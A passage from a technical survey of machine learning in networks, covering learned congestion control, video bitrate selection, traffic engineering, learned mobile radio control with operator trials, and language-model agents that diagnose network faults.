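where *x* is the sending rate. At *x* = 100, the first term is worth about 63. If the round-trip time grows by just one millisecond every second, the second term subtracts 90. Vivace therefore has a strong incentive to slow down as soon as a queue starts to form, whoever is causing it.

### How the four schemes compare

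Mazilu and colleagues tested all four against Cubic and BBRv3 in emulation. Their experiments ran for 404 hours and covered 6,270 flows, with five runs of most experiments. For Orca, Sage and Astraea, they used the developers' published trained models. Most tests used a 100-megabit link with round-trip times from 20 to 200 milliseconds.

They also varied the size of the buffer, the memory where packets wait when a link is busy. They set it to 0.2, 1 or 4 times the amount of data that fills the path, which is the link speed multiplied by the round-trip time. At 100 megabits per second with an 80-millisecond round trip, that amount is one megabyte.

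**Efficiency.** Four flows of the same kind shared a link. With a 20-millisecond round trip, every scheme used most of the capacity, though Orca did slightly worse with the small buffer because it had to resend many packets. At 200 milliseconds, every scheme did worse, and Vivace declined the most. The learned schemes did better on delay. Sage added the least and Astraea also added little, while Cubic and BBRv3 let long queues form. Orca added more delay than the other two trained schemes, even though its reward penalises delay.

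**Fairness between flows of the same kind.** Orca was often less fair than the Cubic rule inside it. With the medium buffer, one Orca flow consistently got more than twice the data rate of the other. Sage shared well when both flows had the same round-trip time. When the round-trip times differed, a case none of its recordings covered, Sage did not consistently beat Cubic.

Astraea was the fairest overall, including between flows with very different round-trip times. However, its developers had trained it only on round trips of 10 to 140 milliseconds, and when four Astraea flows all had a 200-millisecond round trip, the first crowded out those that joined later. The four flows quickly settled at very unequal rates, which shows that rates can be stable without being fair.

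Even within the training range, Astraea performed less well than its original paper suggested. Liao and colleagues had reported a score of 0.991 on Jain's index, where 1 means perfectly equal shares. Mazilu and colleagues found that the published configuration files turned on fair queueing, which makes the link itself divide capacity evenly. They suspect that this improved the original results, but cannot be certain.

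**Fairness to conventional flows.** An operator would have to run any new scheme alongside Cubic for years, so how the two share bandwidth matters a great deal for deployment. With the smallest buffer, Orca took nearly all the bandwidth from Cubic. With the medium buffer, the result depended on which flow started first. If Orca started first, it could measure the path's true capacity and minimum delay, and it then dominated. If Cubic started first, Orca never had an empty path to measure, and the two converged to a fair split. With the largest buffer, an Orca flow that started second got no bandwidth.

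With larger buffers, by contrast, Astraea and Vivace lost most of the link to Cubic. Cubic fills a buffer until packets are dropped, and both schemes slow down as the delay grows. Sage eventually lost almost all of its bandwidth too. Yielding to Cubic protects existing users but leaves little reason to adopt the new scheme. With a small buffer, however, one Astraea flow among several Cubic flows got at least ten times their average rate. Conventional schemes can also take an unfair share of bandwidth, as BBRv3 did when competing with Cubic with the small and medium buffers.

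A small A/B test would therefore overstate Orca's speed where it starves competing flows of bandwidth, and understate Astraea's where it gives up bandwidth to them.

**Changing conditions.** Every ten seconds, this test changed the link's speed to a random value between 1 and 100 megabits per second and its round-trip time to a random value between 20 and 200 milliseconds. Cubic used the available capacity best, with BBRv3 close behind. Astraea used less than half of it, and Sage did worst.

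Mazilu and colleagues trace much of this to how the schemes detect congestion. Orca and Astraea compare the current delay with the lowest delay measured so far. If a path's round trip goes from 40 to 150 milliseconds because the route became longer, they wrongly treat the extra 110 milliseconds as queuing delay and slow down. Their training had included changes in bandwidth at most, never in the underlying delay, which does change on satellite paths.

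The ranking reversed when Mazilu and colleagues held the delay constant and varied random packet loss between 0% and 5%. The trained schemes tolerated the loss and Vivace did even better, while Cubic and BBRv3 slowed down badly. A network with stable delay but random packet loss could therefore benefit from a learned scheme that would be a poor choice for satellites.

The study could not include some newer designs because their developers had not released code or a clear way to reproduce the results. One of them, Jury, addresses Astraea's weakness. Its neural network does not receive the bandwidth as an input and outputs only a range of possible rate changes. A conventional calculation then determines the value within that range, based on how much of the link the flow appears to occupy. According to Mazilu and colleagues, Jury's published evaluation shows it working far outside its training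 conditions.

### A learned controller in a network card

A new scheme is easier to introduce in a data centre, where one company can control every sender, but it has to make decisions very quickly. In the networks that NVIDIA studied, a round trip takes about 10 microseconds, and its engineers wanted each decision within about 2 microseconds.

Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, designed a learned controller for datacenters, later called RL-CC, and trained it in simulation. Its neural network was too large for a network card, which connects a server to the network. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, describe how they made it fit. The card's processors had only hundreds of bytes of memory for the controller and could not do decimal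 arithmetic. Even after the team shrank the network and converted it to whole numbers, a decision took 450 microseconds, or about 45 round trips, and a simpler network still needed 17.

They solved this by *distillation*, which trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. They ran the simpler network in simulation, recorded its inputs and decisions, and fitted a set of decision trees to the recordings. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no comparisons that ends in a number. Ten trees, each at most four comparisons deep, were enough, and the card could run them in 0.9 microseconds.

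In a simulation that assumed the same decision time for both, the decision trees and the neural network performed almost identically. On real network cards, with 64 flows sending to one receiver, the trees achieved 86% of the link's capacity and the neural network only 31%, because its decisions came too late to prevent heavy packet loss.

RL-CC also takes an unusual route to fairness. It multiplies the rate to go up as well as down, which in a simple rule would preserve any inequality between senders. The reward supplies the missing pressure. It is highest, at zero, when

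(RTT inflation − 1.5) × √rate = 0.064,

where RTT inflation is the current round-trip time divided by the time in an empty network. Take rates as shares of the link's capacity. If 100 senders each have 1%, the condition holds at an inflation of 2.14. A sender with 2% at the same inflation gets about 0.09, which is too high, so it should slow down. One with 0.5% gets about 0.045 and should speed up. All senders that see the same delay are therefore pushing towards the same rate.

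Fuhrer and colleagues tested the trees on a cluster of 64 servers with 100-gigabit links. When many servers sent data to one server, DCQCN, a conventional method widely used in data centres, carried slightly more data than RL-CC but with much longer delays. When all the servers sent data to each other, RL-CC carried more data with shorter delays. It also lost fewer packets than Swift, a conventional method from Google, although the team had to write its own version of Swift for the comparison. The hardware was real, but the traffic came from test programs, not customers' applications.

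### Choosing video quality

Adaptive bitrate algorithms offer the clearest evidence of whether gains in simulation carry over to live use. A conventional algorithm such as BBA looks mainly at how many seconds of video are in the buffer, and requests higher quality when there is plenty. Pensieve, introduced in 2017, replaces this rule with a neural network that chooses the quality of the next chunk based on the state of the download and the buffer. The network learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replays recorded download speeds. Its reward increases with bitrate, and decreases with stalls and abrupt changes in bitrate.

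Pensieve beat earlier algorithms by 12% to 25% in its developers' tests, which used recordings and short trials on real networks. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) then compared it with four other algorithms on Puffer, which streams live television. For about eight months in 2019, Puffer randomly assigned each session to one of the five algorithms without telling the viewer. The main analysis covers 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of video.

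| Algorithm | How it works | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Learned prediction, conventional planning | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC-HM | Conventional prediction and planning | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| BBA | Rule based on the buffer | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | Learned decisions | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

The quality score compares each compressed picture with the original, and higher is better. Pensieve delivered a worse picture than BBA. Its stall rate was slightly lower, at 0.17% compared with BBA's 0.19%, but the difference was within the margin of error. Even with at least two and a half years of video for each algorithm, the 95% confidence intervals on the stall rates were between ±13% and ±21% of the average, and a 13% margin around BBA's rate extends below Pensieve's.

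Only 4% of streams stall, and viewing times vary enormously, so chance strongly affects the averages. Yan and colleagues calculate that even a year of video per algorithm would not be enough to reliably detect a 20% improvement in stalls. Many earlier claims rest on trials lasting hours or days, which could easily have shown gains of that size by chance.

Pensieve's simulated advantage over the simple rule thus did not hold on Puffer. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because Pensieve was built to maximise bitrate, while the other four schemes received the quality score of every available chunk. But a much larger trial at Facebook also showed only a small gain. A preprint of *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) reports that Pensieve's developers tested a similar scheme there and raised bitrates by 1.6%. The final paper adds that the test included 30 million streams and found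 no change in stalls beyond statistical noise.

Unrepresentative training data was only part of the problem. When the Puffer team retrained Pensieve on download speeds recorded from Puffer, the overall results were similar. The retraining still relied on replaying recorded speeds, which introduces the bias that CausalSim later addressed.

The team's own algorithm, Fugu, did better by using machine learning for only part of the task. Its neural network predicts how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, and a conventional planner uses the predictions to choose the quality of the next five chunks. Puffer records the actual download time a few seconds after each prediction, so the team could train the network on live data without a simulator.

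The network outputs probabilities instead of a single best guess, which matters because even a small chance of a stall can outweigh a gain in picture quality. One second of stalling lowers Fugu's score by 100 points, as much as losing 100 dB of picture quality. Suppose the planner could raise the quality by 1 dB for the next five chunks, which would add 4 points after subtracting 1 for the visible change. If doing so has a 5% chance of causing a one-second stall, the expected loss is 5 points, so the planner should keep the quality where it is. With a single best guess, the planner would expect no stall and raise the quality. When Yan and colleagues tried a version of Fugu with single guesses on Puffer, its stall rate was five times as high.

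Fugu needed live data to succeed. A version trained in emulation performed worse on Puffer than every other algorithm in the trial. Predictors several months old did as well as one retrained every day, so drift was slow on this service. However, the team could not rule out a sudden failure if the audience changed.

### Dividing traffic among routes

Traffic engineering has an advantage over the other two tasks. If an operator knows the demands and the capacity of each link, it can calculate the result of any routing decision without trying it. A common goal is to choose the splits that minimise

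the largest value, over all links, of traffic on the link ÷ capacity of the link.

In the earlier example, with links of 10 and 5 gigabits per second and a demand of 9, the best split sends 6 north and 3 south, and both links are 60% full. Suppose a new customer adds 3 gigabits per second of traffic that can only go south. With the old split, the southern link would have to carry 6, or 120% of its capacity. The best response is to move 2 of the original 9 from the southern link to the northern one, so that 8 go north and 1 goes south, and both links are 80% full once the new traffic is included.

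A conventional solver finds such answers exactly, but the calculation grows quickly with the number of sites. A network with 1,700 sites has about 2.9 million pairs of sites. With four possible routes for each pair, the solver has to set more than 11 million values, and the demands may change before it finishes.

*Teal*, by Xu, Yan and colleagues (2023), uses machine learning to speed up this step. A neural network structured like the communication network summarises the links and demands, and a learned policy then proposes how to split each demand across routes. Graphics processors can work on all the demands in parallel. The proposals may still overload some links, so a few rounds of a conventional optimisation method reduce the excess. On a network of more than 1,700 sites, using demands recorded on Microsoft's wide-area network, Teal ran 197 to 625 times as fast as other methods for accelerating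 the solver and carried 6% to 32% more of the demand.

Speed does not help if the demands are wrong, and an operator usually has to choose routes before the traffic arrives. The standard approach is to forecast the demands and give the forecast to the solver, but this can produce poor routes even when the forecast is right on average. Suppose the new customer sends either nothing or 3 gigabits, with equal probability. The best split for the average, 1.5 gigabits, sends 7 gigabits of the original traffic north and 2 south. The busier link is then 70% full when the customer is idle and 100% full when it is active, an average of 85%. Sending 8 north and 1 south keeps the busier link at 80% in both cases.

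*DOTE*, by Perry, Frujeri and colleagues (2023), skips the forecast for this reason. Its neural network takes recent demands and directly outputs the splits for the next period. Training applies these splits to the demands that followed, calculates the busiest link's utilisation, and adjusts the neural network to reduce it. Because the formula for utilisation is known, training can calculate which way to change each split without trial and error. On recorded traffic from real networks, DOTE came close to matching a solver that knew the future demands.

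Both evaluations replayed recorded traffic, so they assume that demand does not depend on routing. This assumption is more reasonable here than for video, but not entirely safe, because congestion control slows senders down when a link is full, and a log of their traffic would then understate how much they wanted to send. Good average results on recorded demands also do not show how bad the worst case could be. Tools such as ReGuard search for worst cases and try to repair them.

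Neither system can respond to a burst that lasts less than a second if measurements must first travel to a central controller. *RedTE* (2024) therefore gives each router its own learned policy. As with Astraea, the policies train together on a shared reward and then use only local measurements. This cut the time from measurement to action to less than 100 milliseconds. *RedTE* also built working routers and ran them on a wide-area network connecting data centres in six cities. This is a stronger test than replay, but it was a trial and doesn't show routine use.

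### Use in production

In 2022, Fuhrer and colleagues wrote that no learned congestion control algorithm was in production. Three years later, Mazilu and colleagues wrote that the field was still in its early days and treated deployable solutions as a goal for future research. NVIDIA sells network cards that can run custom congestion control, but the published results for RL-CC come from test clusters. Public evidence is lacking that Orca, Sage, Astraea or RL-CC carried an operator's everyday traffic in 2025 or 2026, although companies do not always disclose what they run.

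Narrower uses of learning have gone further toward everyday use. Fugu served real viewers, though on a research service. Meta reported in a 2024 engineering post, *Optimizing RTC bandwidth estimation with machine learning*, that it had adopted machine learning to help estimate the capacity available to voice and video calls in its apps. That estimate feeds into a larger system. The traffic-engineering systems in everyday use that the research describes are mostly conventional solvers. Teal's baseline, for example, included the optimisation engine that Microsoft was using in production.

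## Learned control of mobile radio networks

Mobile operators have used learned controllers on live customer traffic, which few developers of learned congestion control have done. The decisions range from the angle of an antenna, which might change once a day, to the encoding of each burst of data, which a base station chooses every millisecond or faster. Mistakes can also be more serious than in congestion control, where a badly chosen sending rate slows a download. A badly aimed antenna can leave a street without service.

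### What a controller can adjust

Tilting an antenna down concentrates its signal near the mast and reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but too much tilt leaves gaps at the cell's edge. Raising the power extends a cell's reach but also increases the interference it causes. Handover thresholds determine when a phone moves to another cell. Newer antennas, known as massive MIMO, combine many small elements to aim beams, so software can reshape the area a cell covers without physically moving the antenna.

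An operator can also switch off some of a site's frequency bands when traffic is light. According to *Joint Sleep Mode Activation and Load Balancing with Dynamic Cell Load* (2026), base stations use 60% to 80% of a network's energy, so most of the possible savings are there.

The base station also runs a scheduler, which assigns blocks of time and frequency to phones, and link adaptation, which sets how densely to pack data into the signal.

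### The O-RAN controllers

Equipment makers traditionally built control into their own base stations and kept it closed. O-RAN, a set of open specifications written by operators and suppliers, lets other companies' programs handle part of that control. The design has a slower controller, which runs programs called rApps, and a faster one, which runs xApps. The quickest decisions stay in the base station.

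| Where control runs | Time per decision | What it reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower controller (rApps) | More than 1 second, often 15 minutes or longer | Performance counters, alarms, inventory, outside data such as event calendars | Tilt, beam shape, handover and sleep thresholds |
| Faster controller (xApps) | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Recent reports from cells and individual phones | Individual handovers, each service's share of capacity |
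| Base station | Less than 10 milliseconds | Each phone's signal reports and acknowledgements | Scheduling and encoding |

The slower controller also trains models and sends the faster one policies, such as a preference for keeping certain users on a certain band. An xApp then makes its decisions within those policies.

An rApp connects to the slower controller through a standard interface called R1, which should allow one company's app to run on another's controller. In TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson's Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*, Ericsson says it designed its rApp service to be portable in this way, but that R1 is more mature on some platforms than on others. According to Blackman (2026), in *AI-RAN gets real*, the South Korean operator SK Telecom also considers scaling across several vendors' equipment an unsolved problem. Opening controllers to other companies' apps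 also has risks, since apps with different aims can make conflicting changes to the same setting and a malicious app could misuse its access.

### Antenna tilt and safe exploration

Two 2020 papers from Ericsson and its research partners set up the tilt problem in nearly the same way. For each cell, the controller reads four numbers between 0 and 1. One is the current tilt, and the others are risk scores for coverage, capacity and quality, where quality reflects interference between cells. The controller then tilts the antenna up or down a step or leaves it alone, within a range of 1° to 16°. Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, give the reward as

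−log(1 + coverage² + capacity² + quality²).

The best possible score is zero, when all three risks are zero. But the formula lets the controller trade one risk for another. For example, if one tilt gives a risk of 0.3 on all three measures, the squares add up to 0.27. If another gives 0.5 on coverage and zero on the other two, they add up to 0.25. The second tilt therefore earns the higher reward, even though its coverage risk is higher.

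The coverage score can also miss the people with the worst coverage. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) calculates the score from the signal strength that phones report and the rate of failed connections. A phone with no signal contributes to neither measure. The score has no separate term for emergency calls, so a failed emergency call counts the same as any other failed connection.

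Exploration is a more immediate danger, because a controller that learns by trial and error has to try some bad antenna tilts. Aumayr and colleagues compared a learning controller with a rule-based tilt algorithm already in use, in a simulation of 21 cells and 2,000 phones. At the start of training, the unrestricted learning controller's coverage risk was much higher than the rule-based algorithm's.

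They then placed a "safety shield" between the learner and the network. In one version, a model predicts the risk scores that would follow from the learner's proposal and from the rule's, and the shield applies the proposal with the better score. This depends on accurate predictions. The team trained the model on random tilts from the same simulator. No live network could supply such data, but they report similar results with a model trained on a real network's history.

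The other version follows the rule with probability *k*, which starts close to 1, and otherwise follows the learner, without judging individual proposals. *k* falls by 0.1 each time the average reward over the last two rounds of training is at least as high as over the two rounds before. After about ten such steps, the learner has full control. Because *k* never rises, this version would not return control to the rule if the network later changed and the learner began to do badly.

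With either shield, the learner at first performed about as well as the existing rule, and in most cases it eventually did better. "Safe" here means no worse than that rule, so a shield offers little protection in places the rule serves poorly.

Vannella and colleagues avoid exploration by learning from a log of an existing policy's decisions. Their method departs from that policy only where the log has enough examples. Suppose a situation appears 40 times in the log, and the method requires at least 10 examples of an action before changing how often it is chosen. The old policy tilted the antenna up 8 times, made no change 20 times and tilted it down 12 times. The new policy still tilts up 20% of the time, and the other 80% of the time it takes whichever of the remaining two actions has the higher estimated reward.

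In simulation, with 100 logged decisions, the method raised the average reward from the rule's −0.219 to −0.151. The best policy the team could find scored −0.141, so the method closed about 87% of the gap. The worst 5% of runs also improved, from −0.309 to −0.224.

The reward in the worst cell varied greatly with the number of examples required. Vannella and colleagues suggest that this is because the rule nearly always makes the same choice in the same situation, so the log contains few alternatives. An operator that chose this number badly could therefore harm one cell while the network's average still looked good.

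Both teams worked only in simulation. Vannella and colleagues wrote that the risk of degraded service had kept reinforcement learning for tilt out of real networks, and the shields are an attempt to remove that risk.

### Putting cells to sleep

A typical site covers the same area on several frequency bands. One band stays on for coverage, while the others add capacity and can sleep. Bouton and colleagues use a conventional rule for comparison, in which a capacity band sleeps when its utilisation falls below 10% and wakes when the coverage band's utilisation rises above 25%.

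The learned controller decides every hour, day and night, whether each capacity band should be on or off. Its objective is to minimise the hours these bands are on, under the constraint that the average data rate on the coverage band should stay above a limit of either 50 or 60 megabits per second while a capacity band is off.

The controller draws 100 possible on/off schedules for the coming hours and uses its prediction model to estimate the result of each. It keeps the best 20, draws new schedules that resemble them, and repeats this for four rounds. It applies only the first hour of the best schedule and plans again an hour later. An operator can change the data-rate limit without retraining the model. The controller can still choose a schedule that it predicts will violate the limit, because it penalises such schedules instead of ruling them out.

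In ten simulated scenarios of four days each, the planner achieved better trade-offs between sleep time and service than a reinforcement learning controller trained in the same simulator. Bouton and colleagues also replayed a week of data from the live network. The existing rule had put each band to sleep for 4.5 hours a day, while versions of the planner proposed 11.0 to 18.4 hours. In the worst case, where all the displaced traffic moved to one coverage band, that band would have been more than 60% full in 1.1% to 2.2% of readings, up from 0.4%.

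Much of the extra sleep may have come from longer operating hours, since the rule could act only between 1 and 7 a.m. A fairer test would apply the same thresholds around the clock. The team left a live trial for future work.

The constraint applies to average speed, so a cell can meet it while some users get very poor service. If nine phones get 60 megabits per second and a tenth, at the edge of the cell, gets 1, the average is 54 and the cell meets the 50-megabit minimum. An emergency caller should still find a signal because the coverage band stays on, but the constraint does not ensure that the caller's connection is usable. The planner also does not account for the drawbacks of switching bands on or off, which it did about twice as often as the rule.

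The controller would leave the base station's own wake-up safeguard in place. It would set a band's sleep and wake-up thresholds close to their maximum instead of switching the band off directly, so a large enough jump in demand would still wake the band.

Reported energy savings depend heavily on what the system is compared with. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Saving for Cell-Free Massive MIMO Networks*, simulated a network in which many small access points serve phones jointly. Their learned controller used 56% less power than a network with no energy-saving scheme, but only 30% less than a simple scheme that used just the lightest sleep mode. The 30% saving is the better measure of the value of learning, and it came with slightly more dropped service.

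### Steering users between cells

A phone with no active connection chooses its own cell. It measures the signals around it, adds offsets that the network broadcasts, and picks the cell that ranks highest. The network can therefore steer phones by changing the offsets. Suppose a phone receives a busy large cell at −90 dBm and a nearly empty small cell at −94 dBm, where a number closer to zero means a stronger signal. An offset of 6 dB in favour of the small cell makes it rank as if its signal were −88 dBm, so the phone moves. The phone gets a larger share of the small cell's capacity, but over a weaker signal.

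A learned controller for this task typically reads the load on each cell and the signal strengths that phones report. It acts by changing the offsets or handover thresholds, and its reward usually reflects users' data rates. The main constraints are that the new cell must have room and a signal strong enough to hold the connection.

*Cells on Autopilot* (Illian, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller called CellPilot, which learns how traffic varies with place and time and adjusts network settings to match. In a study using real-world data, it outperformed conventional heuristics by up to 167%, though an operator should not expect that large a gain everywhere.

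Traffic steering and cell sleep affect each other, because users of a sleeping cell have to connect to other cells. *Joint Sleep Mode Activation and Load Balancing with Dynamic Cell Load* therefore jointly chooses which small cells to switch off and which offsets to use to extend the reach of the others, and proposes running both decisions as xApps.

A reward based on data rates can favour settings that leave a user at the cell edge with almost no service. Suppose ten phones each get 5 megabits per second, and new offsets raise nine of them to 8 but cut the tenth to 0.1. The average rises from 5 to 7.2. Many schemes instead add up the logarithms of the rates, which gives slow users more weight, but here that total also rises, by about 0.3. Only a separate minimum for each phone would rule the change out. Emergency calls need such a minimum most, but both formulas treat them the same as video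 downloads.

### Learned link adaptation

Denser encodings carry more data but fail more often when the signal is weak. A base station typically chooses from 28 encodings, guided by the phone's report of its signal quality. The report has only 16 levels and is slightly out of date when it arrives.

Conventional link adaptation corrects for this with an offset that rises a little after each successful delivery and falls after each failure. If the target is a 10% failure rate, the downward step must be nine times as large as the upward one, so that nine successes and one failure cancel out. *From Simulation to Reality* (You, Zhou et al., 2026) notes that the best failure rate for throughput varies from 10% to 30% between environments. A fixed target therefore wastes some capacity.

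Their learned version picks an encoding based on the signal reports, how those reports are changing, and recent successes and failures. Its reward accounts for retransmitted data. Time is the tightest constraint, because the neural network takes about 0.5 milliseconds to choose and more than 5 to train, while a transmission slot lasts between 0.0625 and 1 millisecond. You et al. moved the training to a separate program, which regularly sends updated settings to the one choosing encodings.

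The prototype ran on 4G software and programmable radios, and a simulator used signal measurements from indoor experiments. When the phone was moving, the learned method's throughput was 70% higher than the conventional method's and 40% higher than a statistical method's. The gain was slight when the phone stayed still.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (Demirel, Wang and colleagues at Ericsson, 2025) reports that policies trained on one or a few cells often do poorly elsewhere, and that maintaining a separate model for each of thousands of cells would be burdensome. The team instead trained one policy on many simulated networks with different layouts, traffic and user speeds. In simulations where data was always waiting to be sent, its throughput was about 10% higher than that of a strong conventional method. With fast-moving users, the gain was about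 20%.

### Live trials of learned schedulers

Ericsson sells what it calls an AI-native scheduler, a learned link adaptation feature that runs inside the base station. Its results on live networks come from the companies involved, not from independent research. TelecomTV's *Ericsson and Bell Canada successfully test AI-native link adaptation* covers an early field test. In March, Ericsson (2026) announced a trial with the Australian operator Optus. In May, Ericsson (2026) announced a much larger one with T-Mobile in the United States. Boursorama's *Ericsson et SoftBank réussissent un test pour l'IA dans la 5G* gives results from Japan, and Voice&Data's *BT and Ericsson deploy AI scheduler across EE's London network* describes a full commercial deployment. All the gains below are for downloads. Spectral efficiency is the amount of data carried per unit of radio spectrum.

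| Operator | Scale | Throughput gain | Spectral efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Canada, 2025 | Field tests | Up to 20% | Up to 10% |
| Optus, March 2026 | One site | More than 20% in medium to poor signal | Not given |
| T-Mobile, May 2026 | Large-scale trial | Up to 15% | Close to 10% |
| SoftBank, August 2026 | Several sites | About 10% on average, up to about 50% | About 10% on average, up to about 25% |
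| BT, November 2026 | All of London | 26% on average | More than 13% |

SoftBank's best throughput gain was five times its average gain of about 10%, so an "up to" figure is a poor guide to typical gains. The average is more credible because it is close to what Demirel and colleagues found in simulation.

BT's throughput gain is twice its gain in spectral efficiency, which a simple model could explain. If active users share a cell equally, their average download speed is roughly the cell's capacity minus the traffic it carries. If a cell can carry 100 megabits per second and customers demand 50, the average speed is 50. Raising capacity by 13% to 113 lifts the speed to 63, a gain of 26%. If customers demanded only 20, the same improvement would lift the speed from 80 to 93, a gain of about 16%. London's network may differ from the model, but throughput gains from networks with different loads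 are not comparable.

These trials compared the software with conventional, rule-based link adaptation. Ericsson did not say in its announcements about T-Mobile and Optus how long the trials lasted or how the companies separated the effect of the software from ordinary changes in traffic. BT's trial in North London took place in September 2026 and the company announced the wider deployment on 26 November, so its results cover three months at most. TelecomTalk's *How a Software Update Made EE's London 5G Downloads 26% Faster* notes that BT published neither the speeds before and after nor a breakdown by area. A breakdown would show whether busy cells gained more than quiet ones.

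Orange Spain also ran a live trial of AI in its radio network in Madrid in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial*, and Batelco in Bahrain plans one. In September, Tomás (2026) reported in *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale* that about 15 Ericsson customers had such trials or live deployments.

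### Beam control and Verizon's national rollout

Crowds are a good test of learned beam control because their movements don't fully follow a timetable. At Expo 2025 in Osaka, SoftBank and Ericsson tried a system that reshapes an antenna's coverage as traffic changes. SoftBank (2026) reports about 24% higher 5G download throughput. The company has since deployed the system at large venues in the Tokyo area. RCR Wireless News' *SoftBank, Ericsson use AI to optimize massive MIMO coverage* contrasts the system with preset patterns that change at fixed times, which cannot respond when weather or a schedule change moves the crowd.

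In November 2026, Verizon and Ericsson announced a much larger deployment, in which Verizon would roll out the Ericsson Intelligent Controller, which runs rApps, across the United States by the end of the year. One rApp, which adjusts beam shapes around the clock without human approval, had raised download throughput by up to 8.9% and upload throughput by up to 8% in a field deployment, according to Investing News Network's *Verizon and Ericsson partner to transform AI-native Autonomous Networks*. The announcement gives no average, baseline or duration.

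Verizon has also written an rApp that moves home broadband devices from 4G to 5G and spares staff from dealing with failed handovers. It plans to test and deploy other rApps that detect anomalies, explain their causes and optimise settings in response. The national rollout of the controller lets Verizon run such programs everywhere, but Verizon did not specify in the announcement which of them will be allowed to change the network, or where.

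TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that a system from the Chinese supplier ZTE raised 4G capacity by 11% and peak-hour user throughput by 40% in Ethiopia. The system combines learned beam scheduling with new massive MIMO antennas, which can raise capacity by themselves, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the learning.

*Towards AI-Native RAN* (2025) describes a three-phase trial that China Mobile has planned on its commercial network. One phase covers 5,000 base stations in 31 cities, and a later one adds AI-driven scheduling and coordination between cells.

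### What learning adds to self-organising networks

Rule-based self-organising networks already adjusted antenna tilts and put cells to sleep without human approval. Their rules act when a few measurements cross fixed thresholds, and engineers have to revise them when conditions change. A learned controller can combine more measurements, anticipate demand and treat each site differently. These abilities let Bouton and colleagues' planner find quiet afternoons when a band could be put to sleep, and let a learned scheduler exceed a fixed failure target when channel conditions are favourable.

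Aroua, Arouk and Alizadeh (2026), in *Hybrid AI for AI-Native RAN Control*, argue that rules become harder to maintain and coordinate as networks take on more goals and one control loop's actions change the conditions for another. But they note that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data, struggles with hard limits and offers few guarantees. A rule can enforce a limit directly, such as never switching off the coverage band. Few of the fast controllers they surveyed had an explicit step to turn a learned proposal into a decision that respects such limits. Operators that replace a rule with a learned policy may therefore need to keep the part of the rule that enforces its limits.

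## Language-model agents that diagnose faults and change configurations

The controllers described so far read a fixed set of measurements and adjust a few settings. Repairing a fault is less predictable, because the evidence may be in a customer's complaint, a log file or the settings of a router that nobody suspected. A language-model agent can read all of these. Several large operators use such agents to help find faults, and at least one lets its agent change the network.

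### One incident, from ticket to repair

A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs a program to run commands. The program gives the model the ticket and a list of tools. The model writes some reasoning and requests a tool, such as a ping, which tests whether another machine replies. The program runs the tool and adds the output to the text the model reads next. As Wang and colleagues describe it, this cycle repeats until the model has an answer.

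A test fault from *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) shows how the cycle leads to a diagnosis. Suppose a user complains that a computer called pc1 has lost its connection. The agent receives the complaint and an overview of the network's devices and links, and must run commands to learn anything else.

In one run, the agent pinged pc1's gateway, the router that connects it to the rest of the network, and got no reply. That could mean a broken cable, a failed router or a bad setting. The agent also listed pc1's address settings and routes. Its address was 1.0.0.5 and its prefix length was 30, meaning that the first 30 of the address's 32 bits identify the local network. With only two bits left, pc1 treated just four addresses, 1.0.0.4 to 1.0.0.7, as local. The gateway's address, 1.0.0.1, was outside that range, so pc1 had no route to it. The agent concluded that the prefix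 length was wrong and proposed changing it to 8, to match the gateway, and restoring the route.

FaulT-Bench ends with the proposed repair. In a live network, somebody would make the change and ping the gateway again.

A longer run, of 19 turns, shows why that last check matters. It comes from *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), in which agents make the changes themselves on emulated routers. One task required different routing rules for three destinations behind the same router. The agent added a rule for the first destination and later one for the third, and the router accepted both commands. But when the agent looked up the resulting routes, the first rule had stopped working and the later one was blocking the wrong router. The agent read the configuration and found that the later rule had replaced the first because both applied to the same connection in the same direction.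 It then restored the first rule and moved the later one to another router. A script that stopped once the router accepted the commands would have left the network misconfigured.

### How agents differ from fast controllers

Agents are far slower than the controllers in earlier sections. A GPT-5 agent that Wang and colleagues tested took 359 seconds per incident on average. NVIDIA's decision trees for congestion control were about 400 million times as fast, at 0.9 microseconds per decision. Agents of this kind are too slow to set sending rates, but six minutes is quick for a diagnosis that may take an engineer hours.

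Agents also have a much wider scope than a congestion controller such as Aurora, which reads three numbers per interval and outputs one. The agents that Tseng and colleagues tested had 22 tools, including one that runs shell commands, so nobody could list every action they might take. This breadth lets an agent investigate faults its developers did not anticipate, but it also makes the agent harder to test and exposes it to text that an attacker has placed in a log.

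An agent may also investigate the same fault differently each time, whereas NVIDIA's trees always give the same output for the same measurements. Tseng and colleagues ran each of three agents three times on every scenario. In 8% of agent-scenario pairs, the score varied by at least half the full scale between runs. One successful trial is therefore weak evidence that an agent will succeed next time.

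### RAN Guardian at Deutsche Telekom

Deutsche Telekom put RAN Guardian, an agent that mainly prepares the mobile network for crowds, into live use in Germany in November 2025. In its launch announcement, the company describes several agents built with Google's Gemini 2.5. One searches event listings and social media for upcoming public events and estimates their size and location. Another checks whether nearby antennas can handle the expected traffic, monitors them during the event and recommends measures. A third carries out the measures, for example by reallocating network resources or changing settings, and records the results.

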